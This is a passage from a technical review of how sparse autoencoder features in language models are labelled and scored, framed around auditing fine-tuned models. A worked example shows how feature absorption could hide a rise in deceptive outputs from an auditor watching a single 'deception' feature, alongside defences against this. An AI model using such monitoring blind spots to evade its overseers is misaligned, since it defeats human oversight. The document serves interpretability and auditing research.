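| `[:field color:]` | Any member of the category, such as "red" or "blue" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | A colour in a political context, such as "Green" in "Green Party" |

Labels can combine these elements. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.". The rest of the pipeline stays the same. GPT-4o mini receives a feature's top ten examples, along with a short definition of the language.

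On features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels in EleutherAI's style and 55 for those in the style of Bills and colleagues. They were also more consistent: when the explainer received different samples of the same feature's passages, it wrote an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% and 12.2% for the two older styles. Identical labels make it easier for an auditor to find redundant features automatically.

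In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with semantic regexes than with ordinary labels on 9 of 12 features. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", and its ordinary label added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This misled one participant, whose near miss contained the phrase without expressing anticipation and still activated the feature strongly. Short labels caused other mistakes. After reading `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote just "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

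Semantic regexes are most precise for features tied to particular words. A label for the provocative feature would have to be something like `[:field outrage:]`, which is no clearer than the English word. Semantic regexes also describe only the text that activates a feature, so the label would omit the feature's effect on the model's answers.

### Labels from tagged data

Labels can also come from data that people have already tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature counts as present in a post if it is active on more than a certain share $\tau$ of the tokens. For every pair of feature and tag, the method measures how well the feature's presence predicts the tag:

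$$F_1^{c} = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, $FP$ the number with only the feature, and $FN$ the number with only the tag. The factor $c$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. It depends on $\pi$, the share of posts that have the tag, and $\pi_0$, a reference share that the researchers set to 0.001.

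In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so $\pi$ is 0.01 and $c$ is about 10.

| Threshold $\tau$ | $TP$ | $FP$ | $FN$ | Ordinary $F_1$ (with $c$ = 1) | Calibrated $F_1^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 20% of tokens | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The ordinary score is better at the lower threshold, while the calibrated score is better at the higher one. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a higher threshold helps because users rarely tag secondary topics. A post that mentions baseball in passing has no "baseball" tag, so it counts as a false positive even though the feature correctly detected the topic. With a high threshold, the posts that remain are more often mainly about the topic.

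The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs. They tested the labels by steering Gemma 2 9B. The results on several forums came close to those of LoRA fine-tuning, but prompting the model to include the topic worked better. With the "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

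Removing the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so for these features a label based on inputs was usually a good guide to outputs too. This is compatible with the frequent mismatches Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from SAEs with 131,000 features, and the tags are mostly plain topics.

In an audit, the main limitation would be the list of tags. If the tagged texts were sports posts, no feature could be labelled "manipulation", even if that label fitted it well. With texts that people had tagged for deception or threats, an auditor could search the changed features for those known problems, but a feature for a kind of harm nobody had tagged would get the nearest available tag or none.

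## Label accuracy: scoring descriptions and the scorers' errors

A label implies a prediction about which texts will activate a feature, so researchers can test it on texts that the explainer never saw. Two things make a label accurate. The feature should be active only on text that fits the label (precision), and it should be active on all the text that fits (sensitivity):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

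Here $TP$ is the number of passages that fit the label and activate the feature, $FP$ is the number that activate the feature but don't fit the label, and $FN$ is the number that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

Suppose two invented features both have the label "pressure on a hesitant buyer to decide now", and 100 of 10,000 test passages fit it.

| | Feature A active | Feature A inactive | Feature B active | Feature B inactive |
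|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 19 | 81 | 95 | 5 |
| Passage does not fit | 1 | 9,899 | 405 | 9,495 |

Feature A has a precision of 95% (19 of 20) but a sensitivity of 19% (19 of 100). Feature B has a precision of 19% (95 of 500) and a sensitivity of 95%. The same label would mislead an auditor in different ways for the two features. If feature A stays inactive after fine-tuning, the model may still be pressuring buyers, because the feature misses 81% of such text. If feature B becomes more active, the increase may come from text unrelated to pressure.

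### How easy negatives inflate a score

In most tests, a judge reads a feature's label and then predicts which passages in a mixed set activate the feature. The passages that do not activate it are called negatives. A common score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of negatives that the judge rejects.

A judge who applied the labels perfectly would accept 95% of feature A's active passages. Fewer than 1% of the inactive passages fit the label, so the judge would reject over 99% of randomly chosen negatives, and the label would score 0.97. The 81 passages that the feature missed barely affect the score because they are among almost 10,000 others. Feature B's label would score 0.59. Poor precision therefore lowers the score substantially, while poor sensitivity has almost no effect on it.

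Harder negatives lower this score. Suppose 200 of the passages are sales talk, including every passage that fits the label and all 20 that activate feature A. If the negatives come only from the 180 inactive sales passages, the judge will accept 81 of them, and the score will fall from 0.97 to 0.75.

Random negatives also favour vague labels. The label "sales talk" fits all of feature A's active passages and less than 2% of its inactive ones, so it scores 0.99, higher than the more informative label. If all the negatives were sales passages, it would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

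### The main scores

| Score | What the judge receives | What the judge does | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and text | Predicts the feature's activation on each token | Correlation of 0 |
| Detection | Label and unmarked passages | Decides which passages activate the feature | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Label and passages with marked tokens | Decides whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.5 |
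| Intruder detection | Five passages and no label | Picks the one that does not activate the feature | 20% |
| Generation | Label only | Writes new texts that should activate the feature | Varies by feature |

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring along with their neuron labels. A judge uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of compute because it needs a capable judge and so many predictions. EleutherAI's pipeline uses detection and fuzzing scores, which take less. Fuzzing can expose a label that names the right topic but doesn't specify which words activate the feature. For a feature that responds only to team names, the label "sports news" might do well on detection, but in fuzzing the judge would have no reason to reject a match report in which other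 words were marked.

A low score on any of these tests could mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Intruder detection helps distinguish these cases because it uses no label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a judge four passages that activate a feature about equally strongly and one that activates only other features. If judges can find the intruder but the label has a low detection score, the label is probably the problem.

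Unlike detection, generation scoring starts with the label and checks whether new text written to match it activates the feature, so it measures sensitivity directly. But when a text doesn't activate the feature, the researcher cannot tell whether the label is too broad or the feature misses some examples of the concept.

### Precise features that miss similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked for new passages with the same shared traits and the same amount of variety. They then ran ten new passages through the model and SAE and counted how many activated the feature. In early trials, they also included an automated label in the prompt, which made the new passages less likely to activate the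 feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24.

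A feature might fail to activate on the new passages because they were poor imitations. To check this, the researchers showed raters several real activating passages and one further passage without revealing its origin. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, the raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the real ones. They judged 83% of 24 genuine activating passages the same way. They rated only one of the failed passages as unrelated, and they rated all 16 passages written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features. A smaller problem is that the key word appeared within the first few tokens of many generated passages, and these passages failed more often. This may explain three of the eight features with high label scores and zero sensitivity.

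The 6% figure probably understates the problem for an auditor. The researchers kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens of text, and if at least 90% of those passages still activated it after being cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met both conditions. A feature for a rare trigger, or one that depends on much earlier text, would have dropped out. The test also used new passages that closely resembled known examples, whereas a real label usually covers a wider range of text. A feature could pass this test on ten imitations of its examples and still miss most of what an auditor would understand by "harmful requests".

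Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the text it should respond to because a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor who chooses a larger SAE to get more specific features should therefore be more cautious about treating an inactive feature as evidence that something is absent.

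### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Even a well-chosen score is of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 100 to 270 features per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used:

- four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub
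- five random draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini
- three paraphrases of each label

The researchers always used Gemini Flash as the judge. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they measured purity, which is high when the passages that activate a feature most strongly are those the judge rates as fitting the label.

They summarised reliability with the intraclass correlation,

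$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from one condition to another. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one condition says almost nothing about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives Pythia's value first and Apertus's second.

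| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but changing the passages made a very large difference. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features from one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. Rankings also disagreed between corpora, even between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. Disagreement is easier to explain when the corpora are less alike, since a feature for legal language may rarely activate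 on computer code.

The labels hardly changed between draws. For one Pythia feature, the explainer generated nearly identical labels all five times, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Comparing the wording of labels therefore can't replace repeating the test.

The researchers also used three types of SAE to compare the effect of these choices with that of the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounts for 50% of the variance and the SAE design for 2% in their detailed results, although their main text gives 59% for the draw. The SAE design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. These shares add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so the ICC is a better guide to whether a feature's score is reliable.

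Some details of the experiment make the scores look worse than they might be elsewhere. Detection used ten active passages and ten negatives, so a single changed verdict moves the score by 0.05. Across random draws, the standard deviation of Pythia's detection scores was only 0.05 to 0.06, about one verdict. With so little difference between features, the ICC would be low even if the judge made few mistakes, and a test with more passages might separate the features better. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia features varied widely, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Random errors in individual features would mostly cancel in such a large average, so the draws must have differed in a way that affected most features at once. The simulation prompt asks for one number per passage, not one per token, so the results may not apply to simulation as Bills and colleagues defined it.

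Van der Ben and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and distrusting any score with an ICC below 0.5. An auditor who discards every label below some cut-off after a single draw would be choosing partly at random. The study also used random negatives and did not test how far scores would fall with harder ones.

### Scoring labels without reading them

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts the passages that activate a feature to 17 tokens, which put the strongest activation on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The negative examples also have marked tokens, but the software places the marks with the same random seed each time, so they fall in the same few positions and almost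 never on the ninth token.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without looking at the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that Neuronpedia had used as judges averaged 0.838 on the same tests. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version it had used. If the marks on the negatives were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges'. But negatives also have more marks than positives, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9. A rule that only counts marks reached 0.969, and its accuracy does not depend on their positions.

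Chen gives an upper limit for any rule $g$ that uses only the marks:

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

BA is balanced accuracy, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the possible markings on active passages and on negatives. TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any group of markings. If 98% of active passages and 2% of negatives have a mark on the ninth token, TV is at least 0.96, and a rule based on that mark can score 0.98. If the software marks both kinds of passage in the same way, TV is zero and no rule based only on the marks can score above 0.5. Copying each negative's marks from a random active passage could achieve this, though Chen has not tested the idea.

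Other pipelines have similar flaws. The current version of EleutherAI's Delphi always marks the same position in a negative example, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Delphi had also shown the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it later used to test each label. In the simulation data that OpenAI released with its neuron labels, each neuron's five most active texts come first. Predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, uses detection without marks, so a rule that reads marks would not work on it.

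None of this proves that the language models took the shortcut. GPT-4 could not have done so, because it did not see the order of the texts. On Neuronpedia, the judges were mostly right where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases per judge. However, a model trained on these data may learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's labels and passages, and it achieved 83% of its usual score when trained without the labels. On passages cut at random points from ordinary text, the version trained with labels lost 63% of its score.

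Chen also tested whether the flaw changes which features score highest, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. For 49 features, scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on the randomly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.73. The preregistered test did not show that the passages' layout had reordered the features, but with 49 features and one judge it could easily have missed a partial reordering. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut ones. The randomly cut passages were also longer and included more inactive text, so the layout may explain only part of the drop.

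The most useful comparison for an auditor is with shuffled labels. On the randomly cut passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when each feature had another feature's label. The large gap shows that the judge was using the label. Without this comparison, a score of 0.84 could come from a good label or a badly built test.

### Finding out why a label fails

A score also gives little indication of what to fix. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for sorting features into five categories, of which two are faults of the SAE and two are faults of the explainer. Three researchers experienced in interpretability used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours judging features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

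| Category | Meaning | Features assigned by each expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The label matches the feature's activity | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The label leaves out a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed context | The label leaves out a shared topic or tone | 731; 243; 590 |
| Noisy activation | The feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |
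| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57; 18; 42 |

For each feature, the tool shows labels from three explainers, highlights phrases they agree on, and lists each label's fuzzing and detection scores along with a measure of similarity in meaning. A low fuzzing score with a high detection score suggests that the label fits the general context but misses which words matter. Some faults are visible only when two features appear side by side. In one case, the labels were accurate for each feature separately, but one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and not to "state", which had its own feature.

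All three experts found that noisy features far outnumbered those with inadequate labels. If they are right, better prompts for the explainer would fix only a small share of the failures. But the totals are uncertain, partly because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand. The tool also puts features with low average scores in the "needs revision" group by default, and Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off so that about half the features would fall on each side. This may partly account for why all three experts judged about half the features well-explained. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some features in the noisy category might be polysemantic, or make sense only through their effect on the output.

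To measure accuracy, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand, and the researcher then decided each feature's final category. The measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
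| One expert plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts plus classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand judgments only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Classifier's judgments only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Automated scoring identified only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. An auditor who trusts every high-scoring label would therefore keep many labels for features with no clear meaning.

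Most of the improvement in the table comes from replacing classifier judgments with expert ones, rather than from three experts judging better than one. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so pooling all three experts replaces every classifier judgment in it. This corrected a net 158 judgments, while majority voting corrected 9. The group's score of 0.62 is no better than individual experts' scores on the features they had examined themselves. The reference answers also reflect one researcher's view of the categories, so even a perfectly consistent expert could have scored well below 1.

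### How far people agree

People are often treated as the standard for judging automated labels, but their judgments need the same checks. In the DECODE study, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each person answered at random with their usual frequencies. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well-explained instead of noisy. One expert read the phrases the explainers agreed on before looking at the passages, and later reversed three judgments, including one for a feature labelled "missing" whose pattern had been hard to see. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, and suggest that people look for a pattern in the passages before seeing any automated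 label.

The correction for chance matters because most passages do not activate a given feature, so two people can agree on most passages by chance. Suppose each person selects 4 of 100 passages as matching a label, and only 2 are the same. Their raw agreement is 96%, even though each rejected half of what the other selected. They would agree on about 92% by chance, so kappa is only 0.48.

A user study from June 2026 has a similar gap. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method intended to reduce splitting and absorption in SAEs, and uses GPT-5-mini to score labels. To check this judge, the researchers had three people read activating passages for 30 features, write their own description of each feature, and predict which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each person made 450 predictions, which matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. But the three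 people's feature scores had correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 with GPT-5-mini's, an average of 0.74.

Both results can be true because a 97.3% match still leaves about 12 disagreements per person. Each feature's score comes from 15 predictions, so one disagreement moves it by 0.067. Average scores in this study were around 0.92 for most SAE types. If most features score between 0.87 and 1, a dozen such changes among 30 features are enough to change the ranking of many of them. GPT-5-mini is probably good enough for comparing averages over many features, but less so for deciding which of two features has the better label. Jin and colleagues also found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, though two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

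Intruder detection produced the best evidence of agreement. On 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. People usually did better than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for them to notice. The choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely better than chance. On a separate set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlations with the two were 0.86 and 0.69. However, that comparison used only three to five tests per feature, and the two people were Paulo and Belrose themselves. The test also measures how easy a pattern is to recognise, and people who find the same intruder may still describe the pattern differently.

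Little is known about how reliably people label features. Jin and colleagues had three people describe features but do not report how well the three agreed. Tian and colleagues do not report how well the raters who checked their generated passages agreed, and at least some of those raters were the researchers themselves. None of these studies reports how often two people independently give a feature the same meaning, or how well people agree on features that fine-tuning has changed. An auditor could measure both by having two people separately label the same sample of changed features before either sees an automated label.

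## Features that do not match one concept

When two careful people label a feature differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or the feature may have no single meaning. Kim and colleagues point out that a researcher can fix a bad label by prompting the explainer again, but has to retrain the SAE or drop the feature if the feature itself is at fault.

A feature can fail intruder detection, the test that uses no label, and still have a meaning. A comment on the blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its top-activating examples could look like a random mixture to a researcher who has not studied thermodynamics.

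### Polysemanticity, splitting and absorption

A polysemantic feature activates on several unrelated concepts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on "Pay by Friday or you will regret it" and 3 on "United won 2–0 away from home". The label "threats" covers only part of its activity, and an accurate label would have to be a list. If a developer fine-tunes the model on sports news, the feature's average activation rises, and a feature labelled "threats" appears among the changed features. The auditor can catch this by checking which prompts produced the increase.

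Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower features. Jin and colleagues give the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. "Solve 3x + 2 = 11" then activates one feature and "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees" activates another, where a smaller SAE might have used the same feature for both. Each narrow label can be accurate, but splitting can hide a change from an auditor who ranks features by how much they changed. If fine-tuning raises a concept's average activation by 0.8 and the SAE has split the concept evenly among eight features, each rises by only 0.1, and all eight may fall below the auditor's cut-off.

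In feature absorption, a narrower feature activates instead of a general one on some of the text that the general one should cover. An accurate label for the general feature would have to include these exceptions. Jin and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" and "small", which have their own features.

The three-feature SAE from the introduction shows how this could mislead an audit. If the first number in each activation represents deception, and the second represents whatever is specific to falsified invoices, which occurs only alongside deception, then feature 1 is "deception" and feature 3 is "falsified invoices".

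| Text | Activation | "Deception" feature | "Falsified invoices" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I told her the train was late, but I had never left home." | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| "Change the date on the invoice so the auditors don't notice." | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |

Both activations contain the same amount of deception, and the SAE reconstructs both perfectly. On the second text, however, the general feature is at zero because the narrow feature's decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), supplies all 3 units of deception.

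Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers from each model. Before fine-tuning, 10 contain ordinary lies and 2 contain falsified invoices. After fine-tuning, 8 contain ordinary lies and 40 contain falsified invoices. The number of deceptive answers rises from 12 to 48, but the average activation of the "deception" feature, taking one activation per answer, falls from 0.30 to 0.24. An auditor who watched only that feature would conclude that the model had become slightly more honest. The average for the narrow feature rises from 0.1 to 2, but the auditor would have to search the whole list of features to find it.

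Two checks would help. The auditor could take the dot product of each activation with the decoder direction of the "deception" feature, $d_1 \cdot x$, which gives 3 for both texts. This measure is noisier in a real model because it also picks up other concepts whose directions overlap with deception. Or the auditor could watch all features whose decoder directions are similar to that of the "deception" feature. Here the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, far above what unrelated directions would have in a large model.

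Absorption is hard to avoid because the usual training losses favour it. Representing the second text with separate features for deception and for invoices would take activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7$\lambda$, compared with 5$\lambda$ for the absorbed version. Limiting the number of active features does not help, because the absorbed version uses one feature instead of two. Jin and colleagues prove that both kinds of sparsity favour splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

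Their remedy is to penalise a feature's activations over a whole batch of texts, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, for pairs of features with similar directions. Take a batch with nine ordinary lies and one falsified invoice:

| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 30 + 4 = 34 | 27 + 5 = 32 |
| Batch penalty | $\sqrt{10 \times 3^2}$ + 4 ≈ 13.5 | $\sqrt{9 \times 3^2}$ + 5 = 14 |

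The batch penalty reverses the preference if the general concept contributes much more activity than the narrow one. This was true of 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues examined in SAEs with 65,536 features. However, an auditor working with a published SAE cannot change how it was trained and has to look for absorbed cases by hand.

### Different runs, different features

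SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different set of features. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 experiment in which Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only about 30% of the features had a counterpart in another run. In their own tests on five other models, Delisle and Tan found counterparts for 47–63% of features, counting two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

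If an auditor trained a separate SAE on each of two models, many features would appear new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

A feature that appears in only one of two runs may be an accident of training, but the runs may also have divided the same information differently. One dictionary might contain "lies about money" and "lies about people", and the other "lies to customers" and "lies to colleagues". Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports the second explanation. In that work, individual features often failed to recur, but the spaces spanned by groups of features largely recurred. The stable features also carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction.

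An entry that recurs across SAE training runs is more likely to describe something in the model. An entry that appears in only one run can still be useful, because an auditor can test its direction by steering the model. Training several SAEs also makes a missing entry more informative. If a feature had a 30% chance of appearing in each run, a single run would usually miss it, but it would appear in at least one of five independent runs 83% of the time.

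### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the features that matter most to the model were less stable than other features. They set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and ranked the features by how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the worst affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

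Some SAE features seem vital even though they don't correspond to anything in particular. Researchers have traced this to massive activations, which are unusually large values that early layers write into a few dimensions of the residual stream. These values can cause up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction, which an SAE can reconstruct in many ways. Suppose it has to reconstruct (12, 0), where the first number lies along the dominant direction. One feature with direction (1, 0) could do it with an activation of 12. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could also do it, each with an activation of 10, because their second numbers cancel. Removing the second of these features leaves (6, 8), which has a large error in a direction that should have been empty. Removing the first causes an equally large error, so both features seem vital.

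The two-feature version has activations that add up to 20 instead of 12, so an L1 penalty discourages it, but a TopK SAE that can activate more features than it needs does not. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with counterparts in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share in affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

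An auditor who ranks features by their effect on the model should exclude those partly aligned with the dominant direction before labelling the top of the list. Such features make up about 1% of those in use, and removing the problem left the overall share of features with counterparts at 44–68%. Massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking, but not most of the instability elsewhere.

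They also make reconstruction look better than it is. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only two-thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction, which made up about 0.11% of the total. A nearly perfect reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the dictionary can show what fine-tuning changed. This gap is much smaller in some published SAEs, partly because their developers rescale the activations first.

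### What random baselines say about labels

A more basic worry is that a dictionary that has learned very little might still pass the usual tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They gave each of 3,200 concepts a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations with about 20 concepts present at a time. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and a level of sparsity that matched the data.

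When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An auditor using these SAEs could therefore miss a rare trigger.

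Real activations may not be sums of separate concepts at all, and *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether even a very large catalogue of features could describe a model completely. The second experiment did not depend on that assumption. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three versions in which they restricted part of the training:

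- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
- a frozen encoder, which fixes at random the direction that each feature responds to, leaving only the activation threshold and the decoder to learn

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
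| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept, and a 37-degree turn can raise that to about 0.6. The soft-frozen version's good scores may therefore reflect a lot of learning, and the other two versions are stricter tests.

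Even when a sparse autoencoder's encoder or decoder is frozen at random values, a label with a high score can be correct. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and a label can describe that pattern correctly. With a frozen encoder, the passages whose activations lie furthest along a random direction may still resemble one another, because a model tends to give similar texts similar activations. The label "legal language" is accurate if the feature is active on legal language, but this does not show that the model uses the feature as a unit in its own processing.

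Other researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Automated labels for those features scored about as well as labels for features from trained transformers. One explanation is that text already has sparse structure that SAEs can recover, and random layers largely preserve it. For example, a random transformer still receives a different vector for each word, so an SAE could learn a feature for "return" and an explainer model could label it correctly.

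The random baselines cast more doubt on a feature's label than on its activation shift. If the same frozen SAE measures both models, a difference in activation between them is real even when the feature is an arbitrary direction. The baselines undermine the inference from "this label predicts when the feature is active" to "the model has learned this concept". An auditor could repeat the comparison with a frozen-decoder SAE, which Korznikov and colleagues trained in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. If that produced an equally alarming list, the labels from the fully trained SAE would deserve less weight.

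### Are neurons the better unit?

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs, seemed too polysemantic to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping directions described in the introduction. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer as an alternative to neurons.

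In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's automated neuron labels in 2023 and is now at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread the evidence. Its main estimate, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

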